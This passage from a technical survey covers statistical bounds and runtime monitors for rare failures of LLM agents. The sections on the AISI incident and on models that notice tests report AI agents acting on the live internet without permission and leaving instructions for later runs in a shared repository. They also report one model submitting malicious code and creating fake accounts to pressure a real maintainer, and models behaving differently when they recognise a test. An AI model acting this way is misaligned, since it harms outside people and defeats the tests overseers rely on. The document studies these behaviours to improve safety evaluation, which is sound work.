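Sampling gives a useful upper limit on the probability of a rare failure, but its lower limit stays at zero until a failure appears. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gets a lower limit by exploring the tree of possible texts, which grows one token at a time. The search stops following a branch as soon as its text counts as harmful, because under the paper's definition every continuation is then harmful too. The harmful branches it finds don't overlap, so the true probability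 of harm is at least the sum of their probabilities. This lower limit holds with certainty rather than with 95% confidence, and exploring more of the tree can only raise it.

The tree is far too large to search in full, so Nazeri and colleagues favoured branches that were likely and whose internal activations were closer to those of harmful responses. They identified this difference by comparing the model's activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses. If this guide is poor, the search finds less, but the limit remains correct.

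In four experiments, each on one prompt with responses of up to 128 tokens, they allowed both methods the same 1,000 tokens. These are the results at temperature 1, when the decoder could choose among the ten likeliest tokens at each step:

| Prompt | Model | Harmful samples | Upper limit from sampling (95% interval) | Lower limit from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive, for peaceful use | Phi-4 | 0 | 26.4% | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
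| Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 5.2% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 9.2% | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Ways to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 10.2% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

The upper limits are high because 1,000 tokens are enough for only a few responses. The 26.4% in the first row corresponds to 12 clean responses. The upper and lower limits differ by five or more orders of magnitude. Still, a lower limit above zero proves that the model can produce the text, which no batch of clean samples could show.

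In the first three experiments, a response counted as "harmful" if it contained a word from a short list, even if it named the listed item only to warn against its use. The limits hold only for one prompt and one set of decoder settings. For an agent, the tree would have to include every reply its tools might give, with the right probabilities.

### Are the runs independent?

Most of these bounds assume that trials are independent and have the same distribution. Bensalem and colleagues object that language-model agents break this assumption, because each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, and the same instruction can produce different plans. They conclude that the standard theory does not apply directly.

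Steps in the same run may not be independent, which is a good reason not to count each one as a trial. Suppose an agent makes 300 tool calls in ten runs, and whether it behaves badly depends on the plan it forms at the start of each run. The 300 clean calls then count as only ten trials, and the 95% upper limit on the rate of bad behavior is 26%, not 1%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* makes a similar point about repeated actions on one resource, and therefore treats its required number of clean runs as a minimum.

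But the bounds can use whole runs as trials. A run's starting state, which includes the model and its settings, and the random draws made during the run determine its outcome. If the owner restores the same starting state each time and the draws are fresh, the outcomes are independent and have the same probability of failure, even if the steps within a run affect one another. The owner can also pick each run's invoice at random, and then p is the average failure probability over invoices. The agent may make different plans from the same instruction while its probability of failure stays the same, just as a die with fixed probabilities gives different numbers on different throws.

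The objection is stronger for the system that Bensalem and colleagues propose, which has three layers of safeguards. They want to estimate from execution traces how often each layer works when the previous ones have worked. An agent in normal operation doesn't return to a fixed starting state between tasks, so its traces may well be dependent.

Reruns can also be dependent if the owner restores too little. Suppose that on one day in ten, a fault in an outside service leads the agent to pay outright in 10% of runs, and that the agent never pays outright on other days. The overall rate is then 1%. If all 300 test runs take place on the same day, the chance that they are all clean is about 90%, compared with 5% for independent runs. Broadwater also accepts that shared conditions on the provider's servers can link responses, which would make the calculated uncertainty too small.

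The AISI incident shows a more direct link between runs. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Hyrax (2026), a software company's account of the report, says that agents left instructions for later runs in a shared GitHub repository, an online store for code. Restoring the sandbox would not have removed those messages. The interval of 10% to 36% for Mythos 5 is doubtful because it was calculated as if the 43 runs were independent.

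Davidov and colleagues' guarantee allows the responses to one prompt to depend on each other in any way, provided that the prompts are drawn independently from the same distribution. For an agent that carries information from run to run, the equivalent is to restart a whole series of runs many times and count each series as one trial.

### Does the test resemble deployment?

Independent reruns give an upper limit on the failure rate under test conditions. Extending that limit to deployment requires some knowledge of how deployment differs from the test. If no starting state is more than w times as common in deployment as in the test, the failure rate in deployment is at most w times the test rate. This is because the overall rate is an average over starting states, weighted by how common each state is, and no weight grows by more than a factor of w. With w = 10, 300 clean runs support a limit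 of 9.9% on the failure rate in deployment. If deployment includes states that the test could never produce, no value of w is large enough.

Memory can create such states. An agent that keeps notes between jobs might record that a certain supplier's invoices need no approval, and from then on pay that supplier without asking. Reruns that start with an empty memory will never show this. The owner can instead start each test run from a randomly chosen copy of a deployed agent's memory, but the result will apply only to memories like those copied.

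The model and tools also change. Bensalem and colleagues note that after a model update, the owner has to estimate the probabilities again from new runs. *Many Steps into One* restarts its test whenever it learns that the correct answers have changed, and uses the next, smaller share of the permitted error, so a single 5% error limit covers every version. Decoder settings matter too, and a higher temperature can lower or raise the failure rate. In Broadwater's tests, the failure rate of GPT-OSS fell from about 8% at temperature zero to 3% at 0.8. In a separate example from Nazeri and colleagues, there were no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0.

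Side effects build up in deployment, but not in tests that restore the same starting state before each run. By the hundredth request for approval in a day, the manager may be slow to answer, and the agent may stop waiting. To include such effects, the owner can make each run a whole simulated day. But 300 clean runs then mean only that at most 1% of days include a violation, and each run takes far more computation.

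Removing a safeguard after the test has a similar effect. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes that if reviewers had to approve every action during the test, a clean record may be evidence about the reviewers rather than the agent. The owner needs to record every action the agent proposed, including those the reviewers rejected.

Rare inputs may not appear in the test. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 has wording that always makes the agent pay outright. A batch of 300 runs has a 97% chance of missing it. The limit of 1% is still true, since the actual rate is 0.01%, but it doesn't apply to a supplier who knows the wording and can put it on every invoice.

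Repeating the same prompts doesn't rule out failures on other prompts. Broadwater collected 9,000 responses from each model, but to only 90 prompts. Even if all 9,000 had been clean, up to 3.3% of similar prompts could still have produced a failure every time.

### Models that notice tests

A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. AISI (2026) gives evidence on this problem from its own incident. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The model referred to the maintainer as a "persona", as if this real person were part of the exercise.

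Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the run from just before the model submitted the code:

1. They shortened the transcript to a summary, as agent software commonly does when the context becomes too long.
2. They replaced wording that described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another language model invented the tool results, so nothing reached the internet.
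4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person.

They did this 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 times per model, for ten models. These replays are forks only in a loose sense, because they start from an edited summary instead of the full context and use a simulator in place of the internet.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with all 16 clarifications. By the same calculation as for clean batches, its attack rate in that situation was at least 89% with 95% confidence. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays, which gives an interval from 2.5% to 31%. Across all ten models, the model continued the attack or prepared to in 42% of the replays.

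Once the summary contained about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they gave this answer. An owner therefore can't reduce the number of reruns needed by asking an agent what it would consider acceptable.

To find out how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a defined target, and ran every model on each challenge two to five times. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge:

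| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
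| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The last two models did not attack in any run. If every run had used a new challenge, the upper limits would be 1.0% for Opus 5.5 and 0.6% for GPT-5.5. But each model was tested on only 100 challenges. If the challenge alone decided whether a model attacked, repeating a challenge would add no information, and the limit for both would be 3.0%.

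Neither record transfers easily to deployment. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack where the obstacles are smaller. Opus 5.5 mostly cited scope or harm, but the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment (whether they act as intended) was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from models recognising the test.

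More runs would not settle the matter, because the model may recognise some of them as tests. Suppose it recognises a share a of test runs and always behaves well in those, but fails in the rest as often as in deployment. Its failure rate in testing is then (1 − a) times its rate in deployment, so the owner has to divide the limit by (1 − a), just as for a judge that misses violations. If the model recognises 90% of test runs, 300 clean runs are still consistent with a deployment failure rate of up to 9.9%. The owner can't be sure of a, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

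Awareness of a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have acted differently with real ones. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in such runs as important evidence. Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated while attacking a real person, and OpenAI reported that its models show awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

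## Checking a probabilistic model learned from runs

An owner can estimate how risky an agent's current position is by building a small probabilistic model of the agent from recorded traces and querying it during a run. A failure rate for whole runs doesn't measure this risk. Each state in the model has several outgoing transitions, so the owner can also query the model about choices. Whether the answers are true of the agent depends on how well the model's states match the agent's own.

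### ProbGuard

ProbGuard, whose earlier name was Pro2Guard, learns its model before deployment and queries it while the agent works. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, illustrate it with a household agent that must not stay out of the kitchen too long while the stove is on. The method has five steps:

1. The owner writes the safety rule as AG ¬unsafe. In the branching-time logic CTL, this means that no possible run ever reaches an unsafe state.
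2. The software takes the yes-or-no conditions in the rule. Here they are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is one abstract state.
3. It turns each recorded trace into a sequence of abstract states and counts the transitions. In the example, 31 of the 184 transitions from "stove off, agent in kitchen" lead to "stove on", so the model gives this transition a probability of about 16.85%.
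4. During a run, it finds the current abstract state and uses the model checker PRISM to calculate the probability that the run stays safe from there.
5. If this probability is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops the run or adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning gives the rule, the current state and the risky transition.

Although AG ¬unsafe is a branching-time formula, one trace that reaches an unsafe state refutes it. Wang and colleagues say their framework supports any CTL property, but every rule they test has the form AG ¬unsafe or reduces to it, and none resembles the either-or rule.

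ProbGuard was tested on simulated household tasks from the SafeAgentBench collection, with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero. ProbGuard learned a probabilistic model for each task from 30 traces.

| Intervention | θ | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
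| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

A monitor that stopped runs at random would reduce unsafe runs and completed tasks by the same proportion. With θ = 0.9, stopping reduced completed tasks by 82%. Random stopping with the same loss of completed tasks would leave about 7.1% of runs unsafe, compared with the 2.6% measured, so the model helps pick out dangerous runs. Warnings preserved 80% of the completed tasks and still cut unsafe runs by about two thirds. But Wang and colleagues did not test the same warnings at random moments, so some of this gain may come from reminding the agent of the rule, regardless of timing.

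ProbGuard was also tested on Apollo, a self-driving system that contains no language model. With θ = 0.3, there were no false alarms on safe drives, and each scenario's average warning came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. In three of the seven scenarios, it came less than a second before. With θ = 0.7, the longest average warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but the false-alarm rate on safe drives was 100%, so a warning at that setting gives the owner no information.

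### What ProbGuard's guarantee covers

Wang and colleagues prove that, with enough traces, the model's probability of staying safe is close to the true one. Getting within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes 185 to 1,016 traces if the model uses plain frequencies. A stronger guarantee, which holds uniformly across properties, takes 530 to about 100,000 traces for the household tasks. Wang and colleagues used only 30 traces in their experiments because they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful with little data, not to certify the models.

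Counting failures needs no model and takes about as many runs as the lower figure. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one probability to the same accuracy takes ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 0.1²), or 185 runs.

At the start of a run, the model adds nothing to such a count. Suppose that every recorded run continues until it either finishes safely or becomes unsafe, and that the model uses plain frequencies. Its probability of becoming unsafe is then exactly the share of recorded runs that did, however crude the abstract states are:

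1. Let R be the number of runs, nᵢ the number of times they left abstract state i, and nᵢⱼ the number of times they went from i to j.
2. Each visit to a state j is either the start of a run or an arrival from another step. So nⱼ equals the number of runs that start at j plus Σ nᵢⱼ, summing over i.
3. Divide by R, and write vⱼ for nⱼ/R and sⱼ for the share of runs that start at j. This gives vⱼ = sⱼ + Σ vᵢ × nᵢⱼ/nᵢ, which is the equation for the expected number of visits to j in the learned model. It has only one solution.
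4. The model's probability of reaching the unsafe state u is therefore Σ vᵢ × nᵢᵤ/nᵢ = Σ nᵢᵤ/R, the share of runs that became unsafe.

The model adds estimates for later states, and these depend on the abstraction. ProbGuard assumes that the agent's future depends only on the current abstract state. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover errors from a poor choice of abstract states.

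The stove example contains such an error. The state "stove on, agent outside, limit not reached" covers every moment from the first second outside to the last second before the limit. The model assigns all these moments the same risk, although the real risk rises as the limit approaches. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in the driving rules by adding a countdown to the state. One rule gives the car 100 control cycles, or ten seconds, to respond, and its countdown multiplies the number of states by up to 103.

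A hidden label causes an error that no countdown can fix. Suppose that System B's labeller picks each label half the time, and that paying without approval counts as unsafe. After *read*, the model assigns probability 0.5 to staying safe, but the true probability is 0 or 1, depending on the label. With θ = 0.7, ProbGuard interrupts every run, and with θ = 0.3 it interrupts none.

### AgentGuard

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a tool that learns its model while the agent works. The developer lists the states and actions in a configuration file and adds a line of code that logs each transition. A background process updates the transition frequencies, periodically passes the model to the model checker Storm, and raises an alert or triggers an automatic response when a result crosses a threshold. Koohestani applies the tool to RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs. The states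 are phases such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug", and the actions are the agent's tools.

AgentGuard's model is a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choice of action from the random result of that action, so its main query, Pmax, is the highest probability of success under any way of choosing actions. In Koohestani's example, after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. If a search leads to a fix with probability 0.2 and looking for similar calls does so with probability 0.6, the agent succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. Pmax is 0.6, because it is calculated as if the agent always looked for similar calls. Koohestani proposes Pmax as a prediction of success, but it can be far too optimistic for that use. The maximum probability of failure is a cautious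 estimate, provided that the model is right.

Koohestani presents AgentGuard as a proof of concept, with no bound on the model's error and no measured detection rates.

### Choices the agent never had

A learned model can violate a rule that the agent obeys. For example, merging System B's traces at their common beginnings, as da Silva and de Melo's method does, produces System A, which violates the either-or rule that System B obeys.

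Merging at common beginnings invents choices but no new traces. If the merged model contains *read pay*, some recorded run began that way, so a violation of the payment ban is real. Merging by abstract state can also invent traces, because it can join the first part of one run to the last part of another. Suppose an agent pays regular suppliers straight away and asks for approval for new ones, and the model's state is simply the last event:

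```
  recorded runs             learned model

  regular  read  pay        regular      pay
                                   \    /
                                    read
                                   /    \
  new      read  ask            new      ask
```

The learned model contains the trace *new read pay*, in which the agent pays a new supplier without approval. The real agent never does this, so the model breaks a rule that the agent obeys, even though a single trace is enough to refute that rule. ProbGuard would avoid this mistake because it takes its conditions from the rule, which mentions new suppliers. But it would still miss anything that affects the agent's behaviour without appearing in the rule, such as a private plan.

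Transitions that never occurred in the traces cause the opposite error. If the model uses plain frequencies, it gives them a probability of zero. For example, if an agent asked for approval after each of 30 independent readings, the model gives payment without asking a probability of zero, although the true rate could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence.

ProbGuard addresses this with Laplace smoothing, which adds one imaginary observation of every transition the owner has declared valid. Suppose *ask* and *pay* are the only valid steps after *read*, and *ask* followed all 30 observed readings. Smoothing then gives *pay* a probability of 1/32, or 3.1%. Under this model, the chance of at least one outright payment over ten invoices is 27%. If the agent can't actually pay outright, a monitor with θ = 0.9 will interrupt it even though it is harmless.

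Smoothing also means that the runs no longer determine which transitions are possible in the model. Paying can follow reading exactly when the owner has listed that transition as valid. If the owner lists both *ask* and *pay* as valid after reading, the model breaks the either-or rule whatever the traces contain.

To confirm a rule such as the payment ban or the either-or rule, a model would need to include every choice the agent has. Each abstract state would need every arrow that leaves any of the real states it stands for. Only an available choice can break a rule built from [α], "and", "or" and greatest fixed points, so if such a model obeyed the rule, the agent would too. Recorded runs can't guarantee that a learned model includes every choice, because they show only some of them, so whether the model obeys or breaks a rule, the agent may do the opposite.

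The owner can still use a violation in the model to decide where to test the real agent. If the model has a state with both *ask* and *pay*, the owner can fork the agent after a reading and check whether one copy asks and another pays.

### Monitors for unknown Markov chains

Some monitors have proven guarantees without needing a model learned in advance. The guarantees hold if the system is a finite Markov chain and the monitor can observe its states and detect when the run returns to one. These monitors are meant for properties on which an ordinary monitor never reaches a verdict, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) cites a count by Bauer and colleagues, who took 97 LTL formulas from a collection of common software specifications and found that ordinary monitors never reach a verdict on 43 of them.

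A run of a finite Markov chain almost surely ends up in a set of states that it never leaves, visiting each of them infinitely often. This final set determines whether the property holds. It is hard to identify because the run may first circle for a long time in a set that it will eventually leave.

*Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to restart a system until it produces a run that satisfies the property. Its cautious monitor restarts as soon as the run has closed a loop that would violate the property if the run stayed there. If satisfying runs have a probability above zero, the monitor almost surely restarts only finitely often, and the run after the last restart satisfies the property. But the monitor also cuts off many runs that would have satisfied the property. In one family of chains with n states,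 the run can stay at each state for several steps before moving on, and the monitor restarts the first time the run stays at a state. The average number of steps before the last restart is at least 2ⁿ.

Their bold monitor waits longer before restarting. When it reaches the i-th loop in a run, it restarts only if the loop is bad and the run has left each state in the loop at least α(i − log ε) times. Here α is at least 1 and at least −1/log(1 − p_min), where p_min is a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. The monitor abandons at most a share ε of the good runs. If a run satisfies the property with probability p, the average number of restarts is at most 1/(p(1 − ε)). For a Bluetooth model with p = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, this limit is 10, and Esparza and colleagues measured an average of 6.6 restarts over five trials. The method also works when p_min is unknown if the monitor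 raises α after each restart.

Neither monitor indicates when the last restart has happened, so the owner gets a run that satisfies the property but no confirmation that it does. Restarting an AI agent also does not undo anything the abandoned run did outside its sandbox, such as making a payment.

Fischer's monitor gives a verdict during the run, with a confidence score. Whenever the run returns to an earlier state, the monitor builds a Markov chain from only the states and transitions seen so far, using their observed frequencies as probabilities. Fischer proves that this chain is more likely to produce the trace than any other, except for variants that add unreachable states, which are equally likely to produce it. The property has probability 0 or 1 in this chain, so the verdict is "false" or "true". If the current state is new, the verdict is "?", unless the trace has already settled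 the property.

The confidence score is a likelihood ratio. It compares how likely the trace is in this chain with how likely it is in the best rival chain for which the verdict might be wrong. Fischer finds a lower limit for it as follows:

1. In any rival chain that could produce the trace, some state in the current loop has an exit that the run hasn't taken. Call its probability q, which is at least p_min.
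2. Remove this exit and multiply the probabilities of the state's other transitions by 1/(1 − q), so that they add up to 1 again.
3. The trace becomes more likely by this factor each time it left the state.
4. If the trace left every state in the loop at least m times, the ratio is therefore at least (1/(1 − p_min))ᵐ.

With p_min = 0.01, reaching a score of 100 takes 459 departures from each state in the loop. If an exit could have any probability above zero, the score would never rise above 1, because an exit might always be too rare to have appeared yet.

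A verdict with a score of 100 can be less than 99% certain. Suppose a run passes through 100 states in turn, with a 1% chance at each step of leaving the current one. It has about a 1% chance of staying in any given state long enough to score 100. An owner who accepts the first verdict with that score therefore has a 63% chance of stopping at a state that the run would later have left. The bold monitor allows for this by requiring more visits for each new loop.

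### When the monitor cannot see the states

A monitor often observes only the events of a Markov chain and not its states. Such a chain is called hidden. Esparza and colleagues take earlier work by Sistla and colleagues to indicate that a monitor cannot check properties that require something to happen eventually unless it is given the hidden chain in advance.

Kiefer and Sistla (2016), in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, study monitors that do know the chains in advance. Given two hidden chains, one of which is producing the events, the monitor has to work out which:

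- If both chains produce every finite sequence of events with the same probability, no number of runs can distinguish them. Systems A and B are such a pair when they ask and pay at the same rates.
- If the probabilities differ, the monitor can distinguish the chains by rerunning the system and counting how often some short sequence occurs.
- With only one run, the monitor can make its error as small as it likes only if some set of infinite traces has probability 1 in one chain and 0 in the other.

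Suppose that two agents each decide, at the start of a run, either to ask about every invoice or to pay every invoice without asking. The first agent decides to ask in 60% of runs, and the second in 40%. One run shows only one decision, however many invoices it includes, so if the two agents are equally likely to be running, the best guess about which one it is will be wrong 40% of the time. Enough fresh runs can distinguish the agents, because they ask at different rates.

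Kiefer and Sistla prove that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether one run is enough to tell a given pair of chains apart. When it is, the number of observations the monitor needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. The same algorithm decides whether a monitor can reliably tell the good runs of one known chain from its bad runs. Earlier researchers had wrongly claimed that no algorithm could solve this problem. When the runs can be told apart, one of Kiefer and Sistla's monitors almost surely raises an alarm on a bad run, and the probability that it raises one on a good run is at most ε.

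The owner of an AI agent rarely has a complete hidden chain to give the monitor. Fitting one to recorded events doesn't show which chain is correct, because Systems A and B fit the same events equally well.

### Agents that never return to a state

The monitors for unknown chains depend on seeing the same state again, which never happens if the state is the agent's full, growing context. Fischer's verdict then remains "?" unless the trace settles the property, and the monitors of Esparza and colleagues never find a loop, so they never restart. Limiting the context's length makes the number of possible contexts finite, but far too large to help. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 100,000 positions allow about 10⁴⁶⁹⁸⁹⁷ full-length contexts.

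To make states recur, the owner can ignore part of the context and record only the last event, the phase of the work or a few yes-or-no conditions, but then the theorems may no longer apply. Suppose an agent retries a failed call 499 times and then always gives up, because by then the error messages have filled its context. If the monitor records only "last call failed", the retries appear as a single state that keeps repeating. With p_min = 0.01, the verdict after 499 retries is that the agent will retry forever, with a score of about 150, even though the agent gives up at the next step.

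An owner can use forks to test whether an abstraction hides something important. For example, the owner could pick ten readings that share an abstract state and make five copies of the agent after each one. If the agent had a 50% chance of paying after each reading, the chance that all five copies would agree after every one of the ten readings would be less than one in a trillion. In System B they always agree, because the hidden label already determines what the agent will do. This test can expose a bad abstraction, but passing it does not prove that an abstraction is good, since the tested readings may not include the histories that matter.

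The owner can also redesign the agent so that its real state recurs. Suppose the software clears the context after every invoice and carries over only the number of approval requests still waiting, from 0 to 5. If nothing else in the environment affects later choices, the agent has only six states between invoices and returns to them. A monitor that sees this number can then use the theorems without treating different states as the same. Fischer's score still requires a value for p_min, which the owner may not know. Clearing the context also removes information that may help the agent with later invoices. If the agent keeps notes instead, they become part of its state, and its states stop recurring if the notes keep growing.
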